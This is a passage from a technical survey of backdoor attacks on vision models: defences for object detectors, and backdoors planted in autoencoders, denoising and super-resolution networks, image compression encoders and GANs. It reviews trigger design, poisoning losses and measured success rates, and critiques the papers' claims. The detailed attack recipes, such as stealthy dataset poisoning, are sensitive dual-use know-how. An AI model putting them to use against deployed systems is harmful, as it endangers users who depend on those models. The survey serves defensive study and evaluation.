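A self-driving car can't discard every suspicious frame, because it needs the frames to drive. *ODPure*, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore tries to recover the correct bounding boxes from an image that contains a trigger, using a three-stage method. The defender needs only the detector's ordinary output and a publicly available image-restoration model.

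1. ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage (including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression) at three strengths each.
2. A diffusion model, which Zeng and colleagues adapted from the restoration system DiffBIR, repairs each copy. It has learned what ordinary photographs look like, so it tends to restore real objects better than the remains of a trigger.
3. The detector processes all 45 repaired copies, and ODPure keeps the boxes on which enough copies agree.

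For the last stage, ODPure sorts the boxes by class and computes a distance between every two boxes of the same class:

D = (1 − IoU) + d

Here d is the distance between the centres of the boxes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two boxes count as neighbours if D is at most 0.5. If their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6 and d is 0.02, D is 0.42, so they are neighbours. A clustering algorithm then finds groups in which boxes have at least ten neighbours, and ODPure outputs the most confident box from each group.

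Zeng and colleagues tested the defence on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with VOC and COCO. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) over the four combinations of detector and dataset. The first two columns of figures are for the chessboard trigger, and the last two are for triggers they chose to challenge the defence, a picture of a Poké Ball and a solid white patch.

| Attack | No defence, chessboard | ODPure, chessboard | ODPure, Poké Ball | ODPure, white patch |
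|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 87.7–94.6% | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Disappearance | 69.3–99.9% | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| Generation | 65.1–99.8% | 0.0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

With the chessboard trigger, ODPure removed every false object and restored mAP to within three points of its clean value or above it. It was less effective against disappearance attacks, leaving about a fifth to a quarter of the triggered people undetected.

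The white patch exposes a serious weakness in ODPure. It has no texture for noise or blur to destroy, and the restoration model may treat it as part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure still reduces the ASR by over 60% against this trigger, but the largest relative reduction in their results was 56%, for disappearance in Faster R-CNN on COCO, and the reduction for misclassification in YOLOv5 was about a third. An attacker wouldn't need to know about ODPure to choose such a trigger, since Luo and colleagues had already used a white patch in their zero-size-box attack.

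The voting rule helps explain why some triggers survive, since a false box has to appear in only about ten of the 45 copies. ODPure groups the boxes for each class separately, so a triggered dog could come out with two boxes, "dog" from some copies and "person" from others. Zeng and colleagues report ASR and mAP but not the true detection rate (TDR), so their results don't show how often this happens.

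They also tested the stages separately, on YOLOv5 with the disappearance attack. Without the repair stage, the ASR was still 88.2% on VOC and 94.5% on COCO. With only one kind of damage, a moderate blur, it was 37.4% and 30.0%, compared with 20.8% and 25.4% for the full method. Adding the other 44 copies therefore lowered the ASR on COCO by less than five points. But the blur was the most effective of the 45 options against this trigger, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

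ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it spent running the diffusion model. That is acceptable for checking a dataset or reviewing an accident, but far too slow for use in a moving car.

### Reconstructing the trigger before use

Scanning the model in advance avoids having to check every image. *Django* (2023) and ODSCAN both do this by trigger inversion. Zhang and colleagues write that both methods need the model's weights and training data, but ODSCAN needs only the weights and about 20 clean images per class, which can come from public sources.

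ODSCAN makes the search manageable by treating every attack as a change of class. A detector considers thousands of candidate boxes before filtering them. SSD, a one-stage detector, has 8,732 for an image of 300 by 300 pixels, and nearly all are classed as "background". A trigger that appears to move the box on a bus to the right turns the original box into background and a background box on the right into "bus". The search can therefore use the boxes that the detector already computes before NMS. When Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random rectangles on an image, most had an IoU above 0.5 with one of SSD's boxes.

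The scan then proceeds as follows:

1. ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects of each class and records which other classes gain the most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target class. Poisoning tends to bring two classes close together inside the network, so even a random patch can push an object towards the attacker's target.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch on or around the victim objects. At first, the loss tries to change all of the candidate boxes to the target class.
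3. After a few steps, some boxes respond more than others. ODSCAN gives these more weight and continues, so it doesn't have to know in advance where a false or shifted box will appear.
4. It tests the finished patch on the clean images and decides from the patch's success rate and the confidence of the resulting boxes whether the model has a backdoor.

The last step needs both measures because an optimised patch can fool even a clean detector on more than half of the images. In a backdoored detector, the reconstructed trigger often works on only 50% to 70% of images, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore patterns that merely resemble the real trigger. To get closer to the original trigger, ODSCAN restricts the patch to polygons and optimises their shape.

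The main test was TrojAI, a series of backdoor-detection competitions organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Rounds 10 and 13 used object detectors. AUROC here is calculated over models instead of images, so it is the probability that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. In round 13, ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the best other inversion method and 0.694 for the best method that looked for patterns in the weights. ODSCAN took 430.8 seconds per model.

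In round 10 it came second with 0.951. Cheng and colleagues point out that this round had only two architectures and one dataset, which favours methods that train a classifier on example models. Round 13 varied both, and its 185 example models were too few for that approach to work well.

In their wider tests, with four architectures and six kinds of backdoor, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94. Six scanners adapted from classifiers averaged 0.61.

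ODSCAN's shortcuts also limit it. It assumes that a trigger works mainly on nearby objects and turns one specific class into another. Global misclassification breaks the first assumption, and SPONGE and BLINDING break both. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ODSCAN found none of the backdoors of these three types, so its accuracy was 50% in every comparison.

Wang and colleagues also attribute ODSCAN's poor performance to its search method, saying that it optimises a patch of a single colour and so can't reconstruct a chessboard. This could explain why it also did poorly on BadDet attacks that do act locally. In additional tests with these attacks and two more architectures, its mean AUROC was only 0.58. The competition result is sound evidence that ODSCAN works on triggers like those in TrojAI, but weaker evidence that it works on patterned ones.

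### Two parts of the network that disagree

The next two methods detect backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) presents a defence that Wang and colleagues call module inconsistency analysis (MIA). It checks for disagreement between the two stages of Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network and the classification head. The stages are inconsistent if the region proposal network gives a region a high score for containing an object but the classification head labels it background. MIA computes an inconsistency score for each proposal, averages the scores and flags the model if the average is too high.

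The defender has to be able to read the output of both stages, so the method can't work on YOLO, which has only one. The method also depends on the backdoor being mainly in one stage. An attack that corrupts both stages together, as SPONGE and BLINDING can, may leave little disagreement between them to measure.

### Counting classes before non-maximum suppression

*DistScan*, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, looks for backdoors using the many weak predictions that both one-stage and two-stage detectors make before non-maximum suppression. The classes of these predictions roughly follow the class frequencies in the training data, so if people made up 30% of the annotated objects, "person" will be common among the weak predictions. A backdoor changes these proportions, even on images without a trigger. For example, an attack that relabels objects as "person" makes "person"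 more common, and one that hides people makes it rarer.

DistScan runs the detector on clean images, discards predictions with a confidence below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. It then compares the resulting distribution P with the training distribution R, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, R) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M), where M = (P + R)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/m) for two lists of probabilities p and m. If the training data contained 70% people and 30% cars, a clean detector whose weak predictions are 68% people and 32% cars has a divergence of about 0.0002. A backdoored detector with 85% people and 15% cars has a divergence of about 0.016, roughly 70 times as large. DistScan flags a model if its divergence exceeds a threshold.

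The defender needs the class frequencies of the training data and the model's predictions before NMS, but not its weights. An online service would not normally provide the pre-NMS predictions. For YOLOv5, the clean images can be ordinary photographs. For Faster R-CNN, Wang and colleagues use crops of single objects, ten per class, because its classification head learns from separate regions instead of whole scenes.

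The next table gives the accuracy of all three scanners on the same Faster R-CNN models. Each row covers 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors, so misclassifying one model changes the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

| Attack and dataset | DistScan | MIA | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE, VOC | 97.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SPONGE, COCO | 91.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100.0% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
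| BLINDING, COCO | 94.4% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 91.7% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 100.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

On YOLOv5, DistScan's accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 100%. Its overall average was 96.99%. The paper highlights a lead of 27.32 percentage points over the best other method, but that figure covers only MIA, and therefore only Faster R-CNN.

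MIA failed to detect SPONGE because it flags high inconsistency scores, and on both datasets every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one (AUROC 0.00). The score still separated the two groups perfectly, so a defender who flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones might have caught these models. This would not help with global misclassification on COCO, where the AUROC was 0.40 and the two groups overlapped.

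DistScan's reported figures for Faster R-CNN are probably optimistic. For every method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test models. DistScan's AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold and was never below 0.91 in these tests, but it does depend on other settings. Raising the confidence limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy on Faster R-CNN and COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using random whole images instead of crops lowered it from 96.3% to 67.6% on VOC. Both changes affected accuracy on YOLOv5 much less, so DistScan looks more dependable there.

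DistScan can also detect backdoors that affect single objects. Its mean AUROC on VOC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN, in tests that used BadDet's generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks and added YOLOv8 and DETR to the architectures.

None of these attacks is designed to keep the class counts normal, but an attacker might be able to do so. For example, relabelling equal numbers of triggered cats as dogs and triggered dogs as cats would leave the totals unchanged. The model's supplier may also provide the class frequencies. A supplier who had relabelled thousands of objects as "person" could report the altered counts, which the detector's predictions would match more closely than the true ones. For a public dataset such as COCO, the defender can count the objects independently.

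### Which defence covers what

The next table summarises coverage in words rather than numbers because the defences were tested on different test sets. "Whole-scene attacks" are global misclassification, SPONGE and BLINDING. The table omits fine-tuning because it is used to remove a backdoor without first checking whether one exists.

| Defence | False objects | Relabelled objects | Hidden objects | Whole-scene attacks | Detectors |
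|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | Good in the original test, weak in the re-test | Good in the original test, weak in the re-test | Good in the original test, weak in the re-test | Weak against global misclassification in the re-test, somewhat better against BLINDING | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5, DETR |
| TRACE | Good on YOLOv5, weaker on the others | Good on YOLOv5, weaker on DETR | Good, except with natural objects as the trigger | Good against BLINDING, mostly good against global misclassification | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5, DETR |
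| ODPure | Good, except with a white patch | Good on YOLOv5 with a chessboard, poor with a white patch | Partial | No results for SPONGE or BLINDING | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 |
| ODSCAN | Good in TrojAI, weak with BadDet triggers | Good in TrojAI, weak with BadDet triggers | Good in TrojAI, weak with BadDet triggers | Fails | Four architectures, including SSD and Faster R-CNN |
| MIA | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial against BLINDING and global misclassification, fails against SPONGE | Two-stage detectors only |
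| DistScan | Mostly good | Mostly good | Mostly good | Good | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5, YOLOv8, DETR |

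## Autoencoders and other networks that turn one image into another

A plain autoencoder has no labels to falsify, so an attacker who wants a different output has to change what the loss compares. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) did this in *BAAAN*, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on autoencoders and on GANs. For GANs, the trigger goes in the noise vector instead of an image.

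### Comparing the output with the wrong image

The attacker trains the autoencoder and handles some batches normally, with a loss L(x, x̂) that compares each image x with the output x̂. On the other batches, the attacker makes two changes:

1. The training program pastes a coloured square into a corner of every image.
2. The loss becomes L(x_t, x̂), where x_t is a target image of the attacker's choice and x̂ is the output for the image with the square.

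The network thus learns to return the original when there is no square and the target when there is one. Its architecture and loss formula stay the same. Salem and colleagues tried two targets. One was the same image for every input, and the other was the inverse of the triggered input, in which a brightness of x becomes 1 − x.

When the target is a fixed image, the encoder can map every triggered input to the same latent vector, since nothing else in the input affects the output. The vector has to hold more if the target is an inverted copy of the input, because the decoder needs both the picture's content and a signal that makes it invert the picture.

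The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 32 by 32) and CelebA (celebrity faces, scaled to 128 by 128). The square was white on MNIST and pink on the others, and covered 2% to 5% of the image. Salem and colleagues made a triggered copy of every training image and trained on both. The table gives mean squared errors (MSE). The clean columns show the increase in error over an autoencoder without a backdoor, and the triggered columns show the error between the output and the attacker's target.

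| Dataset | Clean, fixed target | Clean, inverted target | Triggered, fixed target | Triggered, inverted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.00069 | +0.00050 | about 0 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.00057 | +0.00087 | about 0 | 0.0107 |
| CelebA | +0.00077 | +0.00042 | about 0 | 0.0036 |

MSE works well here because the target differs from the input almost everywhere, though it can stay low when an error is confined to a small patch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0107 means a typical error of about a tenth of the brightness range, so the inverted CIFAR-10 pictures are recognisable but not exact.

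The loss of quality on clean images is negligible in absolute terms, as Salem and colleagues say, but not in relative terms. With the inverted target, the backdoored CelebA network had an error of 0.0031 on clean images, which puts the error of the same network without the backdoor at about 0.0027, so the backdoor raised the error by roughly 16%. The fixed target raised it by nearly 30%. A user who had a network of the same design without the backdoor could measure that difference, but someone who downloads a model because they can't train one has nothing to compare it with.

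### Would this fool an anomaly detector?

In their introduction, Salem and colleagues list bypassing anomaly and fraud detectors among the possible harms, but they don't test it. An anomaly detector of this kind is an autoencoder trained only on normal examples. It reconstructs each new input and computes a score,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A network that has seen only undamaged machine parts, for example, reproduces a scratch badly, so a scratched part gets a high score.

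It follows from this definition, without any experiment, that neither of the two targets would produce a bypass. The score compares the output with the input, and both targets are very different from the input. If the network inverts a pixel of brightness x, the squared error there is

(x − (1 − x))² = (2x − 1)²

which is 1 for a black or white pixel and 0 only for a medium grey. For an image whose brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/3, about a hundred times the CelebA network's ordinary error. The trigger would set off the alarm.

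A fixed target has the same problem, even in the attacker's best case. Suppose a camera photographs identical parts in identical positions, and the fixed target is a picture of a perfect part. When the input shows a scratched part with the trigger, the network returns the picture of the perfect part, so the input and output differ only by the scratch and the trigger. An autoencoder without a backdoor would ideally return the same picture, so the detector still finds the scratch.

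The published backdoor would therefore cause false alarms. That could help someone who wants operators to stop trusting the detector, but it wouldn't get a damaged part past the camera.

For a bypass, the network has to reconstruct an anomaly well when the trigger is present and badly when it isn't. The target for a triggered anomaly is therefore the anomaly itself, as in an autoencoder's ordinary loss. A data-poisoning attacker could in principle achieve this part by getting triggered anomalies into the training set, whereas both of Salem and colleagues' targets require control over the loss. Limiting the effect to images with the trigger is harder. A network that learns to reproduce scratches with a pink square next to them may learn to reproduce scratches in general, and a test on parts with known scratches would then expose the backdoor.

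A researcher would measure a bypass by counting the triggered anomalies that score below the detector's threshold. The errors in *BAAAN* instead measure the distance to the attacker's target, which can be small even when the anomaly score is very high. The fraud detector that Salem and colleagues cite also works on accounting records, where a coloured square has no obvious equivalent.

### A bug in place of the photograph

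Denoising and super-resolution networks both learn from pairs of images. A super-resolution network, for example, learns to enlarge photographs from small and large versions of the same scenes. An attacker can falsify the target image in each pair.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, nevertheless assume an attacker who trains the network and offers it for download. Whenever the trigger is present, the network should return a picture of a bug that has nothing to do with the input. The attacker minimises

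‖F(x) − y‖ + ‖F(x + t) − y_b‖

where F is the network, x an ordinary input, y its correct output, t the trigger and y_b the bug.

The trigger is a *universal adversarial perturbation* (UAP), a single faint pattern, computed in advance, that affects a network's output on almost any image. Jiang and colleagues start with random noise and a clean network. They take ten photographs in turn and adjust the pattern in small steps to move the network's output towards the bug, never changing a pixel by more than 15 of 256 brightness levels. The pattern therefore pushes the output towards the bug even before backdoor training begins.

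The two parts of the loss can conflict, as they do in the SPONGE attack on detectors. One of the remedies that Jiang and colleagues tried, called PCGrad, compares the gradients of the two tasks. If they point in partly opposite directions, it removes from the backdoor gradient g_b the part that works against the main gradient g_m:

g_b − (g_b · g_m / ‖g_m‖²) g_m

Suppose g_m is (1, 0) and g_b is (−1, 2). Adding them gives (0, 2), which makes no progress on ordinary images. PCGrad changes g_b to (0, 2), and the sum becomes (1, 2), which improves both tasks.

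Jiang and colleagues measured success with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is 1 if they are identical. The next table gives the results for denoising with PCGrad. In the last column, the trigger is an ordinary 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner of a 128-by-128 image.

| Network | Clean output, no backdoor | Clean output, UAP backdoor | Triggered output compared with the bug, UAP | Clean output, patch backdoor |
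|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.8936 | 0.8939 | 0.9991 | 0.7372 |
| SCUNet | 0.8839 | 0.8753 | 0.9986 | 0.7667 |
| MPRNet | 0.9081 | 0.9151 | 0.9995 | 0.7452 |
| MIRNet | 0.9172 | 0.9060 | 0.9994 | 0.8575 |
| ESRGAN | 0.9112 | 0.9086 | 0.9992 | 0.4988 |

With the UAP, the networks returned an almost perfect bug and denoised other images about as well as before. The patch also produced the bug, but it ruined ordinary denoising, which any user would notice. This may be partly because a patch in the corner has to change the output everywhere, while the UAP is present at every pixel. That can't be the full explanation, because a photo filter also alters every pixel, and DPIR's clean score fell to 0.6800 when a filter was the trigger.

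The choice of trigger mattered even more for super-resolution. With ESRGAN, the SSIM between the triggered output and the bug was 0.9969 for the UAP and 0.9907 for a fixed pattern of random noise, but only 0.2688 for the patch. PCGrad mattered less than the choice of trigger. For denoising with the UAP, fixed weights of 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the backdoor gave nearly the same final scores as PCGrad, although training took longer to converge.

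The victim of this attack is the person looking at the picture, who sees a bug instead of a photograph. The swap is obvious, so the attack can be used for sabotage or for showing people offensive pictures, but not for deceiving them. Jiang and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which two people who share the network use it to pass hidden pictures to each other.

They tested several defences. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the original training data for up to 50 epochs did not help, and the SSIM between the triggered output and the bug never fell below 0.9978. Compressing the inputs harmed ordinary denoising more than it harmed the backdoor. In their test of hidden pictures with DPIR, the recovered image still had an SSIM of 0.9415 after they compressed the input to 40% quality.

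STRIP, which flags inputs whose outputs stay the same when other images are blended in, also failed. Jiang and colleagues adapted it by blending each suspicious input with 400 clean images and measuring how much the outputs differed. Triggered and clean inputs gave nearly the same results because blending destroyed the faint trigger pattern.

### Poisoned pairs that a reviewer can see

An attacker who only publishes a dataset can use the same idea by replacing the second image of some pairs. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with reference-based super-resolution, in which a network enlarges a small photograph by copying fine detail from a sharp reference picture of something similar. They put the trigger in the reference picture and left the small photograph unchanged. They argue that users examine the small photograph and the result but hardly look at the reference.

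In each poisoned pair, a single picture containing letters, buildings and plants replaces the correct output. The network's usual loss is unchanged. It adds the pixel differences between the output and target images to the differences between the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from them. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of 11,871 training pairs and tested six kinds of trigger on two networks. The table gives SSIM for some of these triggers on the CUFED5 test set.

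| Network and trigger | Clean output, no backdoor | Clean output, backdoor | Triggered output compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASA-SR, photo filter | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.955 |
| MASA-SR, white patch | 0.774 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| MASA-SR, colour shift | 0.774 | 0.640 | 0.064 |
| TTSR, photo filter | 0.764 | 0.698 | 0.088 |
| TTSR, white patch | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.104 |
| TTSR, added reflection | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.400 |

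The attack works well on MASA-SR with the right trigger. The colour-shift trigger probably failed because MASA-SR's training program randomly changes the colours of its training images, which teaches the network to ignore such shifts. On TTSR, no trigger reproduced the target on any of the three test sets. Yang and colleagues write that most triggers compromised the model and that the attack generally did better on MASA-SR, but this understates how badly the attack did on TTSR.

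Performance on clean images also depended on the test set. When the trigger was a slight warping of the reference image, MASA-SR's clean SSIM fell from 0.774 to 0.721 on CUFED5, but from 0.898 to 0.409 on a set of manga drawings. A user who tested the network on a second kind of image would have noticed the drop.

A reviewer could find this attack before training. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the same picture is the target output for more than 2,300 unrelated photographs, so a search for duplicates would find it immediately.

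Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, set out to fix this weakness. Their attacker also publishes a dataset, and has no access to the victim's network. Instead of replacing the large photograph y, the attacker changes it slightly, choosing the altered version y_p to minimise

‖f(y_p) − f(y*)‖² subject to ‖y_p − y‖ ≤ ε

Here y* is the target picture and f extracts features with a substitute super-resolution network. The altered photograph looks roughly like the original to a person, but its features in the substitute network are closer to the target's. The attacker adds a faint trigger to the small photograph, computed separately for each image to make the substitute network's output as wrong as possible while limiting the visible change. A genetic algorithm then selects the poisoned pairs that have the largest effect on training.

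Guo and colleagues used the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) to measure how well the poisoned photographs are hidden. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Replacing the photographs with an unrelated picture, as in Jiang and colleagues' attack, gave a PSNR of 5.25 and an SSIM of 0.10 against the originals. *BadSR* gave an SSIM of 0.69 and a PSNR of 28.97, which means a typical change of about 9 of 256 brightness levels.

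The altered photographs have an SSIM of 0.69 with the originals, which is not very high, though the paper describes them as almost identical. LIIF, one of the tested networks, reached an SSIM of 0.82 without a backdoor when it enlarged photographs from the same collection to four times their width and height. By this measure, the poisoned photographs differ more from the originals than LIIF's enlargements do. A reviewer who skims the dataset would probably miss the changes, but one who compares the large photographs with enlargements of the small ones might notice them.

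Making the false image look like the original also limits what the backdoor can do. Given the trigger, a network that learned the poisoned pairs perfectly would output a slightly altered photograph, not the target picture, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot produce the complete target. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they trained a classifier to detect whether an output contains the target's features. The classifier was 92.42% accurate on its own test images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR was between 80.91% and 90.10% for five networks and three test sets. The PSNR of clean outputs fell by at most 0.19.

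Most of this success comes from the altered photographs rather than the special trigger. With the same photographs and an ordinary BadNets patch, the ASR was 79.70% to 89.78%. The genetic algorithm helped most when few images were poisoned. In LIIF, it raised the ASR from 50.35% to 68.42% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only from 90.22% to 91.92% at 30%.

### Fooling the next model in line

Cameras and medical systems may use one network to clean or enlarge an image before a classifier or detector analyses it. A backdoor in the first network can make the second one fail, and scanning the second network's weights would reveal nothing because the backdoor isn't there. Even ODPure, which cleans images to protect a detector, uses a restoration network that the user has to trust.

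Jiang and colleagues built such an attack by changing the denoising network's target from a bug to the correct, noise-free photograph with a second faint pattern added. This pattern makes image classifiers fail, but to a viewer the result looks like an ordinary denoised photograph. They computed the pattern with one classifier, ResNet152, and tested it on three others with ImageNet photographs. The attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of triggered images.

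Success here means the classifier's label differs from its label for the noise-free photograph. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often ordinary denoising changes the label, so some successes may not be due to the backdoor. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

The pattern makes object detectors report objects that aren't there. It was made using one version of YOLOv3, and the attack succeeded on 68% to 87% of triggered VOC images with three other versions. On clean images, switching to the backdoored denoiser lowered the detectors' mean average precision (mAP) by at most 3.8 points and sometimes raised it.

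The best defence in these tests was *adversarial training* of the second network, which means training it on images altered to mislead it. This reduced the attack's success rate to 36–46% for classifiers and 45–60% for detectors, but also lowered accuracy or mAP by about 3 points.

Since *BadSR* doesn't produce the complete target picture, its main harm also falls on the next model. Guo and colleagues report success rates of 67% to 79% against three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 70% against three detectors on VOC, counting any wrong classification or detection as a success. These figures lack an important control, because the published comparison tests the super-resolution network without a backdoor only on clean images. The trigger is designed to make a super-resolution network's output as wrong as possible, so it could mislead the next model even without a backdoor. Testing the same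 triggered images on a network without a backdoor would separate the two effects.

The trigger is also too slow to compute for the published method to attack live video. Each image's trigger took 71 seconds on an A800 graphics card. The UAP takes longer for some networks, but the attacker computes it once and can then add it to any image.

### Larger files, worse pictures

Learned image compression uses an autoencoder instead of a format such as JPEG. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers and rounds them, and an entropy coder writes them to a file. A number the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The decoder rebuilds the image from the file. Training minimises R(x) + λD(x), where R is the number of bits used for image x, D is the squared error of the rebuilt image and λ sets the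 balance between them.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that poisoning is difficult in image compression for the same reason as with any autoencoder. Their attacker therefore takes a trained compression model, retrains only its encoder on public photographs, leaving the decoder and probability model unchanged, and passes the model on. A recipient with an unmodified decoder would still get the wrong picture, because the encoder has already corrupted the compressed file.

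A second network, T, adds the trigger. It cuts the image into patches and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses and which describes each patch as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then changes the strength of some of these patterns, by an amount that depends on the patch, and converts the result back into pixels. The typical change is limited to 0.005 of the brightness range, or little more than one of 256 levels. The attacker trains T and the encoder together, with one of three losses:

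| Goal | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Larger files | R(x) + λ max[D(x), D(T(x))] − βR(T(x)) |
| Worse pictures | max[R(x), R(T(x))] + λD(x) + βλP(x, f(T(x))) |
| A wrong answer from another model | L(x) + αL(T(x)) + βL_DS[η, g(f(T(x)))] |

In the first row, the minus sign makes the loss fall as the encoder uses more bits on triggered images, while the other terms keep image quality high. In the second, f is the whole compression model and P is the PSNR of its output, so training lowers image quality while keeping the file size nearly the same. In the third, L is the ordinary compression loss, g is another model that analyses the image, η is the attacker's target output for g, and L_DS measures how far g's output is from η.

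The max terms replace a separate weight that is hard to set. If the error is 0.002 on a clean image and 0.005 on its triggered version, training reduces only the triggered image's error until it is no longer the larger of the two. This prevents either error from growing unchecked while the other falls.

Each goal has a different victim. Larger files raise costs for whoever pays to store or transmit them, much as SPONGE wastes a detector's computing time. Worse pictures harm the viewer. The third attack targets models that recognise faces or divide street scenes into roads, cars and people, and the viewer may notice nothing.

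Yu and colleagues tested the attacks on two compression models and report that one encoder can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger. In one of their examples, the trigger greatly increases the file size, and in another it severely corrupts the output picture, although the triggered inputs look the same as the originals.

A change of about one brightness level is easy to destroy. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, found that their earlier trigger was vulnerable to light blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, which a defender can apply with little computation before the image reaches the encoder. They then restricted the trigger to the wave patterns that these treatments affect least, and added a second stage that trained the encoder only on triggered images treated in these ways. They report that this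 makes the attack significantly more resistant, so treatments that stop the first version may not stop the second.

Encoders are also part of latent diffusion models, a common type of text-to-image generator. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor there can defeat checks for the watermarks that identify AI-generated images.

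## GANs: a trigger in the noise vector

A GAN's generator takes only random numbers as input, so the trigger has to be a particular noise vector or a particular value within one. This makes the backdoor harder to activate than one in a detector, because the noise normally comes from the owner's software, while anyone can hold a printed patch up to a camera.

### One value set to −100

Salem and colleagues use a single value in the noise vector z as the trigger. Users normally draw every value of z from a standard normal distribution. To activate the backdoor, the attacker does the same but then replaces the last value with −100. The probability of drawing a value that low is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the backdoor won't activate by accident. The other values still vary, so each triggered vector can produce a different image.

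The attacker controls training and adds a second discriminator. The first, D, compares images made from ordinary noise with real images from the normal dataset. The second, D_bd, compares images made from triggered noise with images from the attacker's target set. The generator G tries to fool both and maximises

½ E[log D(G(z))] + ½ E[log D_bd(G(z_bd))]

where z_bd is a noise vector with the trigger. Suppose D gives an ordinary image a 0.5 chance of being real, and D_bd gives a triggered one only 0.1. The objective is then ½ × (−0.69) + ½ × (−2.30), or about −1.50. If the triggered images improve until D_bd also gives them 0.5, it rises to −0.69. The generator therefore gains most by working on whichever kind of image is less convincing.

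Salem and colleagues tested the attack on the same three datasets as their autoencoder attack. The target was a subset of the normal images: the digits 0 to 4 for MNIST, cars, birds and planes for CIFAR-10, and women's faces for CelebA. On ordinary noise, the backdoored generators had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 4.4 for MNIST, 8.7 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for CelebA. These scores were 0.8% worse, 1.25% better and about 2% better, respectively, than those of generators without a backdoor. The triggered images had a higher (worse) FID than images of the same classes from a clean generator, but Salem and colleagues consider the values comparable.

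With these targets, every triggered image looks normal by itself, and only the mix of images is wrong. For example, a company that uses a generator to produce a balanced set of faces would get only women.

Salem and colleagues also tried targets that differ more from the normal output. When the target was a single image, the generator reproduced it with a mean squared error of about zero. They then trained a CIFAR-10 generator to draw MNIST digits when triggered. Its ordinary images had an FID of 8.7, which they describe as 1.6% worse than a clean generator's, and its digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse.

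The backdoored generator has an FID of 8.7 in both CIFAR-10 experiments, which counts as better than the clean generator in one and worse in the other. The percentages imply clean FIDs of about 8.8 and 8.6, so these differences of one or two percent probably reflect variation between training runs more than any effect of the backdoor.

A value of −100 is easy to block, because software that rejected any value beyond ±6 would discard only about two in a billion ordinary draws. Salem and colleagues note that other triggers are possible. An attacker who expected such a check would need a trigger that looks like ordinary noise.

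### Which triggers are possible

Rawat and colleagues define their two goals, fidelity and stealth, in terms of probability distributions. For fidelity, the backdoored generator G* should produce images that follow the target distribution when given vectors from the trigger distribution. For stealth, it should produce images that follow the distribution of the real data when given normally sampled vectors.

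The trigger and target distributions can each be a single point, which gives one vector that produces one image.

Their Proposition 1 states two conditions that follow from these goals. The first is that the attacker needs at least as many triggers as target images, because a generator returns only one image for each vector.

The second condition applies when the target images and the normal images have nothing in common, such as offensive pictures from a generator of dinosaur cartoons. In that case the triggers must have zero probability under normal sampling. If they came up once in 1,000 draws, a generator with perfect fidelity would produce about ten offensive pictures for a user who generated 10,000 images.

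A trigger with zero probability can still look ordinary. A continuous distribution such as the normal gives every individual vector probability zero, so the attacker can draw one at random and use it as the trigger. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the probability is tiny rather than zero.

When the target images overlap with the normal ones, as Salem and colleagues' digits do, triggers can have a positive probability of being sampled without making the attack less stealthy. Rawat and colleagues give two more examples of overlap. A generator meant to produce unbiased data could produce data biased against a disadvantaged group, and one meant to produce anonymous records could produce real personal information.

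### Why adding target images to the training data fails

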